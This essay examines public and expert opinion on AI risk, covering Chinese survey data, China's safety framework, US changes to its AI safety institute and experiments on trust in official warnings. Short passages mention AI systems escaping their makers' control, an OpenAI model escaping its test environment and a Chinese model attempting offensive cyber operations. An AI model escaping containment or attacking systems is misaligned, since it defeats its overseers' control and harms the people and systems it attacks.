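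Qian's argument exposes a weakness in polls that ask whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks. People can say yes because they think AI is useful or because they think refusing it would be ruinous. Edelman partly separated the two views by making respondents choose whether people like them would gain greatly from generative AI or be left behind. Only 26 percent of Chinese respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 54 percent of Americans. Most Chinese respondents seem to expect to gain from AI, though they may still be anxious about what would happen if they were left behind.

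### Can the surveys be trusted?

Chinese respondents may hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Researchers can estimate how many do so with a list experiment. A random half of the sample sees a list of harmless statements, and the other half sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so no individual reveals their view of the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated share of people who agree with it. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, for example, that share is about 60 percent. In list experiments in China, approval of the Communist Party was between 50 and 70 percent, compared with above 90 percent in direct questions.

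Self-censorship is therefore common on the most political questions, but opinions about AI are less dangerous to express. Corvino and Li worried that students would censor themselves because they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and thought the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the most politically sensitive. Yet students named surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, which is not a safe answer in a country with extensive state surveillance. Their support for regulation was also close to the 82 percent found in one American poll. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, most Chinese employees admitted breaking their employers' rules on AI. Criticising government policy would be riskier than giving any of these answers, and Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

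Respondents' tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests may also inflate some results. Edelman listed thirteen things that might make people more enthusiastic about generative AI, and between 62 and 73 percent of Chinese respondents agreed with each one. Sixty-two percent said it would help if they saw fewer media stories about AI "nightmare scenarios", the highest share in the five countries. Either such stories reach more Chinese people than the content studies suggest, or many respondents were just agreeing with the suggestion. This tendency cannot explain the answers about being left behind, because that question offered two opposite statements.

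Online surveys also miss people without internet access and usually underrepresent poor and rural people. The absence of people who are offline cannot by itself explain China's optimism. About 92 percent of the population is online, so even if everyone else distrusted AI, Edelman's figure for trust would fall only from 87 to about 80 percent.

The larger problem is that people who join online panels differ from other internet users. Edelman set quotas for age, gender and region in China but not for income. Among its Chinese respondents, 36 percent of the poorest quarter expected to be left behind, compared with 21 percent of the richest quarter, so a more representative sample would probably show more worry. But even the poorest quarter in China was less worried than the richest quarter in the United States, where 47 percent expected to be left behind. The gap between the countries would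 disappear only if the people missing from the Chinese panel were much more pessimistic than its poorest members.

Chinese optimism about AI is probably real but overstated in surveys, because respondents censor themselves and samples are unrepresentative. Economic growth, and the habit of adapting that came with it, explains more of this optimism than official messages do, though no survey has measured the effects of growth and messaging separately.

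### Official warnings about loss of control

The Chinese government has described severe AI risk more explicitly than its publicity suggests. In September 2024, a national standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework listed the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It also included the risk that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

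Other official texts are more general. A July 2024 Communist Party decision on economic reform included a system for overseeing AI safety. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, asking countries to assess risks promptly, test AI systems and work towards a shared safety framework. Most of the plan was about development, cooperation and access for poorer countries. It described AI's risks as unprecedented but was much less specific about catastrophe than the framework.

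Senior scientists have been blunter. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. He and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In May 2024 Zhang, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, who chairs a government expert committee on AI governance, co-wrote a paper in *Science* with Western colleagues including Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked AI development could end in an irreversible loss of human control.

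These scientists have kept their standing. Yao and Xue hold prominent posts, and officials have borrowed some of the same ideas. Japanese regulators had been afraid to plan for a meltdown because doing so would contradict their promises of safety. Chinese officials, by contrast, have written about how people might lose control of AI while promoting it. One reason may be that they promised AI would be controllable and did not claim that it already was. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, since it wants to keep control of society.

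Chinese citizens could read their government's official warning, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission hid its worst estimate from Americans, but they had little reason to come across it. The framework is a technical document for companies and regulators, the scientists often spoke abroad or in English, and state media present AI mainly through new products and jobs. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 49 percent of Chinese respondents were aware of any regulations or policies on AI in their country, so the share who know the framework's passages on loss of control must be far smaller. The student survey came five months before the framework, and nobody seems to have tested whether the framework's publication changed public opinion.

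The Chinese government's precautions against AI risk are harder to judge than its statements. Corvino and Li wrote in 2024 that Beijing had not yet made major investments in safety research. If they were right, the government was complacent about a danger it had itself described. Xi Jinping has since addressed the World AI Conference himself. One contributor to DigiChina's expert forum on his speech, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, wanted to see whether the speech would speed up technical safety research or bring tighter control of the industry.

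### Fear for jobs in 2026

By 2026, the clearest worry about AI in China was about jobs. Youth unemployment was close to 17 percent. Associated Press' *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) describes a software engineer in Beijing who lost his job, along with 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked that question. Chen's *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* (2026) reports that office workers feared their employers would "optimise" them, a euphemism for dismissal. Some economists thought that state policies favouring AI might weaken the wider economy, according to Associated Press' *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt to the* (2026).

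S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that roughly half of adult internet users in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in India and South Korea. Yet in Edelman's survey, Chinese respondents were half as likely as Americans to expect to be left behind. Many Chinese people apparently think they could lose a job to AI and still gain from it overall, which fits Qian's description of people who see no alternative to adapting.

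This worry has not produced a backlash like the American votes against data centres. But Chinese citizens cannot put such a measure on a ballot, and organising a protest is dangerous, so the lack of visible opposition is weak evidence that they accept what is happening. Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026) reports that companies cut posts quietly and avoided mass layoffs to preserve stability, which has also made job losses less conspicuous.

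The state-run People's Daily ran articles presenting data labelling, AI video production and the training of industrial robots as exciting new careers. But on 23 October 2026 the State Council told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast they introduced AI in industries that employ many workers. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers it new for so senior a body to call so clearly for slower adoption, though the government still strongly favoured spreading AI. The State Council's aim was to protect jobs rather than to prevent a loss of control over AI.

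## AI researchers and officials under governments that promote AI

Several Chinese scientists have warned of losing control of AI and kept their posts, although their government promotes the technology. Experts in some earlier state programmes were under more pressure. Japan's nuclear safety myth discouraged regulators from writing rules for severe accidents, and American biologists publicised reassuring findings about recombinant DNA in 1977 partly to head off legislation. A government's optimism about AI might change what experts believe, what they say in public, or which research they can get funded. These effects can occur separately, so a scientist may still fear a catastrophe while writing grant applications that mention only cybersecurity.

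### What AI researchers believe

A widely quoted 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues included a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

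Grace and colleagues also worded the question in other ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean estimate of 14.4 percent for extinction within 100 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Quoting the 5, the 16 or the 38 percent figure from the same survey could give very different impressions of what researchers think.

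The choice of respondents can matter even more. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, attendees answered a similar question, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part in a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10, misinformation at 9 and jobs at 7.

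O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. The 3 percent figure is weak support for that, because it measures salience. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The categories also divide catastrophic risk among several answers. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, 1 percent named human disempowerment, and some answers about malicious use may have been about weapons. Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment.

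The survey gives better evidence on how researchers compare with the public. Only 9 percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an official survey the year before. Less than 1 percent of researchers, but 36 percent of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives. Yet both groups picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers were more hopeful than the public mainly because they saw more benefits. A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found that 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

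A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found much more alarm. In late 2025, when the American, British and Chinese governments were all promoting AI, 272 experts from several countries rated 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, answering in several rounds and revising their answers if they wished after seeing what the others said. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, and the concentration of power.

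That study defined "catastrophic" broadly, counting a million deaths but also a financial loss of $100 billion, which could happen without anyone dying. The results therefore do not show that experts had come to think extinction more likely since 2023, although they are evidence against the idea that official optimism had made experts in general dismiss severe harm.

None of these surveys can show whether state promotion changed researchers' beliefs. The London team's online survey had respondents working in 92 countries, but the team reported only one comparison by country, which found no substantial difference between those in Britain and the rest. The team compared respondents in universities, firms and the public sector, but did not compare them by source of funding. The survey also ended six months before Trump returned to office. Nobody seems to have asked the same researchers the same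 question before and after a government began promoting AI.

### Renaming the American institute

The evidence about speech is more direct, because the US government has changed the instructions it gives to its own experts. The US AI Safety Institute, created in 2023 under President Joe Biden, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In February 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to dismiss many of the institute's staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Most of them were recent hires, whom the administration was dismissing throughout the government, so the plan alone does not show hostility to safety research.

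The changes in language were more deliberate. In early March 2025, NIST sent an updated research agreement to the more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations that had joined a consortium to work with the institute. In the agreement, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The administration said it wanted to rid AI of "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas". That reason fits "fairness", a politically disputed idea, much better than it fits "safety", since whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a factual question. By April, the directive on bias had also begun to reach government scientists, according to Whitford's *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science,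 politics* (2025).

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long served as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models, but focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

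The word "demonstrable" may make research on losing control of AI harder for scientists to justify. They can test today whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they can't fully demonstrate how people might lose control of a model that nobody has built. Lutnick also gave the centre a mild double mandate, which was to test American AI while also "enhancing" innovation and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.

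FedScoop judged at the time that the centre's main role was more or less the same despite its new name. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre was expanding its tests through agreements with more companies. Later that month NIST renamed the consortium too, dropping "Safety" from its name and adding the promotion of American AI to its aims. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The consortium got six task groups, including a revived one on chemical and biological security, but none was specifically about losing control of AI.

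### What government scientists can publish

The centre's freedom to publish became a bigger issue in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The order let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order.

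Members of both parties objected. The Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House that public findings helped researchers and businesses, and asked it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd (2026)). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked why CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)).

The pause was only partial. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. However, the administration had little reason to suppress a warning about a foreign competitor's product.

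The centre had also lost two directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July. By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, but others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. The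 White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his scientific advisers.

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, withheld its accident estimate in 1965 mostly because it feared the public's reaction. The case for keeping the testing rules secret is weaker. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them,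 despite agreeing to a settlement in September. Whatever the motive, Americans now hear less from the federal experts who test the most powerful models.

### Research money

Grants could influence many more scientists than one small centre does, but the evidence of a cut in safety research is thinner. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, opened a programme on the safety of AI systems with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme awarded $10.9 million. "We consider safety paramount," NSF said when it announced the awards. The programme has since closed, but this is not evidence of a policy change in 2025, because the last deadline in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) was in January 2024, a year before Trump took office.

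Some of the same research has continued in AI Forge, a programme that describes it instead as national security research. NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have set out 15 research challenges for university-led teams, and officials and industry helped to choose the challenges. The subjects include AI control and interpretability, which means making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers worried about catastrophe study both. The programme follows the 2025 Action Plan, which had recommended research on controlling advanced models.

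A university team might therefore do much the same experiments as before and call them security research. The new label could still affect what researchers study. Defence agencies have obvious reasons to fund research on whether a military system obeys orders, but their reasons to fund research on whether anyone should build a more powerful system are less obvious. The two programmes are too few to show whether federal spending on AI safety rose or fell overall.

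### Warnings, company money and careers

Some experts spoke out forcefully in 2026, which is the strongest evidence against a general silencing of experts. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development, and Trump wrote his "hoax" posts in reply. Yoshua Bengio, who had said in 2023 that he saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, continued to lead the international report on AI safety after the summits turned to other subjects. The warnings and that summer's incidents may also have influenced the government. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

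These people are unusually secure, however. Amodei and Altman run large companies, and Bengio works in Canada. A young scientist at NIST, or one whose laboratory depends on a federal grant, has more to lose, and what happened to Burns might make them cautious. No survey seems to have asked American researchers whether they avoid talking about catastrophic risk, so it is unclear whether less famous experts feel as free to speak as those who have issued public warnings.

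Company money may influence researchers more than official optimism does. In the London survey, most researchers thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This may be because people come to share their employer's interests, or because less worried people take jobs at AI companies. Company researchers still had concerns about AI, and were slightly more likely than university researchers to name jobs as their main worry.

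People can also have financial or career reasons to raise alarm about AI. Philanthropists who fear catastrophe have paid for safety research, and a scientist who has built a career on that research has an incentive to think the danger is large. Executives may gain from warnings that make their products seem powerful. These interests are a reason to examine an expert's evidence as well as the conclusion, but we cannot infer from them which conclusion is right.

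### Elites and local officials

Experts advise on AI policy, but other people decide it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested what people in seven countries wanted from regulation, using a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair of invented proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This random variation let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

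People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety before innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant.

Elite respondents also preferred safety, but less strongly than others did. "Elite" meant people with high education, a high income, and a managerial or professional job, so few of them can have been officials. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the comparison as exploratory. The elites had a stronger preference than others for putting governments in charge instead of companies, so they were not simply against rules. They may expect to gain more from AI, or may have heard more of the economic case for it. The study cannot separate these explanations. If politicians mostly talk to people like this,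 though, they may underestimate how much the public wants safety to come first.

Officials' own views can change quickly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be harmful rose from 35 to 55 percent.

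Both surveys came before the federal campaign of 2025, so they cannot show whether it reassured local officials. They show that Republican officials were willing to support regulation when no president was telling them the danger was a hoax. In these surveys, 57 percent of officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to make them. But by 2026, towns across the country were deciding whether to allow data centres.

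## Experiments on official reassurance, trust and warnings

An official reassurance should calm people more if officials would have been unlikely to give it had the danger been real. If officials would have said "safe" either way, people learn nothing from hearing it. Researchers have tested how people actually respond to reassurance, praise and warnings by showing them invented news, short texts and headlines.

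### What the word "safe" is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous, and an agency then calls it safe. The agency might be candid, or it might be a promoter. Officials at both kinds of agency call every safe technology safe. Candid officials also call 20 percent of dangerous technologies safe, because they miss some dangers, while officials at a promoter call 95 percent of them safe.

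Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous. Officials at the candid agency would call 920 safe, including 20 dangerous ones, so a technology they call safe has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous (20/920), down from 10 percent. The promoter's officials would call 995 safe, including 95 dangerous ones, so the chance falls only to about 9.5 percent (95/995). In general, if officials call a dangerous technology safe with probability *q*, the chance that a technology they call safe is dangerous is 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

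A listener who mistakes the promoter for the candid agency will put the danger at 2 percent when the evidence warrants 9.5. The listener becomes complacent by reasoning correctly from a false belief about the speaker. After discovering the mistake, the listener should raise the estimate more than fourfold, to 9.5 percent, despite learning nothing new about the technology. That is still slightly below the original 10 percent. To end up more frightened than before the reassurance, the listener would have to draw a further conclusion, such as that officials hid the danger because it was large.

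When a technology really is safe, officials at both agencies say so, so a listener can't tell which agency is speaking even after many correct reassurances. Suppose the listener considers the two equally likely. If officials call a technology safe and it proves dangerous, the chance that they work for the promoter rises from 50 to 83 percent. If they correctly warn of a danger, the chance instead falls to 6 percent. A logical listener could therefore lose trust after one failure and gain none from years of accurate reassurance. Real officials also raise false alarms, and the public seldom learns so clearly who was right.

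### Losing and gaining trust

The psychologist Paul Slovic found a similar imbalance in real people. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he reported how people rated 45 possible news items about a nuclear power plant by how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news had the larger effect, a pattern called the trust asymmetry. Slovic concluded that trust is "typically created rather slowly" but that a single mishap can destroy it.

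Slovic had published only the share of people who gave the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, used all the answers and still found the asymmetry. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and employees drunk at work were among the items that lowered trust most. News that a local board had the power to close the plant was among those that raised it most, perhaps because such a board could act even if the managers insisted that all was well.

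Slovic thought that bad news weighs more partly because it usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas a day of safe operation hardly registers as an event. But many people already disliked nuclear power and may have believed the bad news more readily because it confirmed their opinion. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found in two surveys that the effect of news depended on people's existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. In the nuclear case, good news had more effect on people who already trusted the managers, and people who distrusted them found bad news more informative.

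To test this explanation, J. Richard Eiser and Mathew White, psychologists at the University of Sheffield, wrote six good and six bad news items. They told participants that the events had happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect on trust for nuclear power, but good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals. White and other colleagues found the same reversal with food additives, where bad news had more effect for colourings and good news had more effect for vitamins.

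White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, predicted that the tendency of bad news to lower trust more than good news raises it would be weaker for general policies than for single events. In their test, good policies at a nuclear plant raised trust by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and bad policies lowered it by 1.68. Single good events raised trust by 0.83, while single bad events lowered it by 1.55. Officials may therefore gain more trust by adopting a binding rule, such as one requiring careful staff training, than by announcing that an inspection went well.

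Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested the trust asymmetry outside the nuclear industry by surveying 396 people in Britain about genetically modified (GM) food. People with clear views for or against GM food interpreted events to fit those views, but among people with intermediate views, bad news still had more effect than good news. The trust asymmetry may therefore be strongest among people who have not made up their minds, the group a government most wants to persuade.

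Settled opinions can persist even after a major disaster. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew modestly, both to new plants and to an existing one about 16 kilometres away, but people's earlier opinions still strongly predicted their later ones.

These studies mostly assume that people first decide whether to trust a regulator and then whether to accept a technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, tested this against the reverse order using three sets of British data on GM food. The reverse fitted better, and people seemed to trust regulation because they already accepted GM food. If so, a campaign to build trust in regulators might do little to win over opponents, who would distrust anyone who approved the crops. Such surveys cannot establish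 which attitude came first, but they are a reason to doubt that low trust always causes opposition.

### Misses, false alarms and cover-ups

Officials can warn of a danger that is real (a "hit") or one that is not (a "false alarm"), and they can give reassurance when there is no danger (an "all clear") or when there is (a "miss"). *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) used these four categories in two experiments. Participants read about two events of each kind, one in which the risk managers were open about what had happened and one in which they were not.

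People trusted managers more when the managers had taken signs of danger seriously than when they had dismissed them. Openness also increased trust, while whether the managers had been right mattered less. In the nuclear version's open false alarm, managers shut the plant and warned residents, then found that the warning system was faulty. Trust rose more after this incident than after an open hit, in which the danger was real.

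Trust fell heavily only when managers concealed a miss. It fell much less when they admitted one, even though they had ignored corrosion in a storage tank and caused a toxic leak. This supports Slovic's claim mainly for mistakes that officials conceal. In another experiment by the same researchers, a single doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe also slightly lowered participants' trust in doctors in general.

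The results partly match the invented example. Even a mistaken warning is evidence that officials do not always say "safe". But participants in the experiments knew for certain whether each danger was real. When British ministers said beef was safe in 1990, people had to judge them before anyone knew whether their reassurance was an all clear or a miss. The experiments also did not include several false alarms in a row, which might reduce trust.

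### Praising benefits without mentioning risk

Much state promotion does not mention safety. The planners of Atoms for Peace, for example, mostly described medicine, farming and cheap power. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested whether such praise can make a technology seem safer.

According to the affect heuristic, people who like a technology rate it as both useful and safe. In one study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. Some had about five seconds for each answer, while the others could take their time. The average correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. Students with less time apparently relied more on a general impression of each item.

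The second study came closer to an official campaign. More than 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts all described either high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described almost unlimited electricity, less dependence on imported oil and a growing economy. The instructions mentioned that the technologies also had risks, but the text left them out.

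Texts about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology usually also moved readers' average rating of the other in the predicted direction. For example, after reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. But individual responses varied widely. The texts changed the judgement they were about in the intended direction in only half of all trials, and the other judgement moved as predicted in fewer than half of those.

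*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same technologies and texts and plans registered in advance. The table gives the average change, on a ten-point scale, in the judgement each text did not address.

| Content of the text | Judgement it left out | Predicted change | Actual change |
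|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

The first row is the most relevant to state promotion. Reading a paragraph of praise for a technology lowered participants' ratings of its risk by about 0.6 points, though the paragraph gave no evidence about accidents. Finucane and colleagues argue that a very useful technology may be either safe or dangerous, because governments tend to ban only technologies with high risk and low benefit. Learning that a technology is useful is therefore no reason to think it safe. However, the fall was small, and participants gave their second ratings immediately after reading.

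It is less certain that feelings caused the change. Efendic and colleagues note that neither they nor the original team showed this directly. Some participants may have reasoned instead that nobody would praise a technology so highly if it were dangerous. Under a simple affect heuristic, a useless technology should also seem less likeable and therefore riskier, but the second row shows no such effect. None of the three technologies was AI, which many people already use and may judge from experience.

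### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly tested warnings. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set, three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and the rest were British. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

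Headlines about existential risk led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

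Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as many critics argue, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

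The title of their article slightly overstates the evidence, because the experiments could have missed a small distraction effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that even if individuals can worry about both kinds of harm, talk of extinction might still change which problems governments regulate or which research they fund.

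The group that read about AI's benefits most resembled an audience for official optimism. But Hoes and Gilardi's article focused on the warnings and did not discuss whether reading about the benefits made a catastrophe seem less likely. If the results for nuclear power carry over to AI, it should have had that effect.

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch people. Its *Paper Summary* reports that after a single news article or video, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had more effect than articles. But the study had no control group, so some people may have given the answer that seemed expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

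A warning can change people's estimate of a risk without making them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The aim was to find messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

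This method ranks messages against each other and does not measure their effect on beliefs. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written sentence can lower a theme's score. That happened with mental health, where a single line about an AI therapist accounted for much of the low score.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The third explanation fits the results best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they did moderately well, and best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Misuse of AI to make such weapons is a catastrophic risk too, so the test does not show that every warning of catastrophe fails. The organisations behind the test want to mobilise the public on AI and were looking for messages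 that would do so.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An elite cue should most affect people who trust the leader and have no firm opinion of their own. Engagious, an American research company, tested something close to this in the summer of 2026 with focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

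In the July round, a script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment. It was much more persuasive. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

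The researchers also tried an optimistic script about better health, abundant food and economic growth. Participants did not believe many of its claims, or accept that AI would solve its own energy problem. This suggests that praising AI's benefits does not automatically reassure people, at least when the promises sound miraculous. Participants in both rounds supported specific safety rules, and in the first round they did so whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

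These findings are suggestive at best, because focus groups are small and the August script also differed in other ways, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The executives are not party leaders, so a conservative who ignores Altman might still listen to the president. Both rounds took place before Trump called the danger a hoax.

A direct test would show Republicans and Democrats the same statement dismissing AI risk, and tell a random half of each party that Trump had made it. If Trump's name lowered concern among Republicans and raised it among Democrats, that would help explain the partisan gap in the polls. Values can also divide people without a statement from any leader, as they did in 2006 when Americans read balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology.

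### Reassurance repeated for years

Governments repeated their reassurances for years while people also heard from critics, and none of these experiments reproduces that. Slovic's participants rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the archived description of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). Eiser and White note that they did not examine the effect of several events in a row. Participants in the studies of benefits and of AI headlines took part only once.

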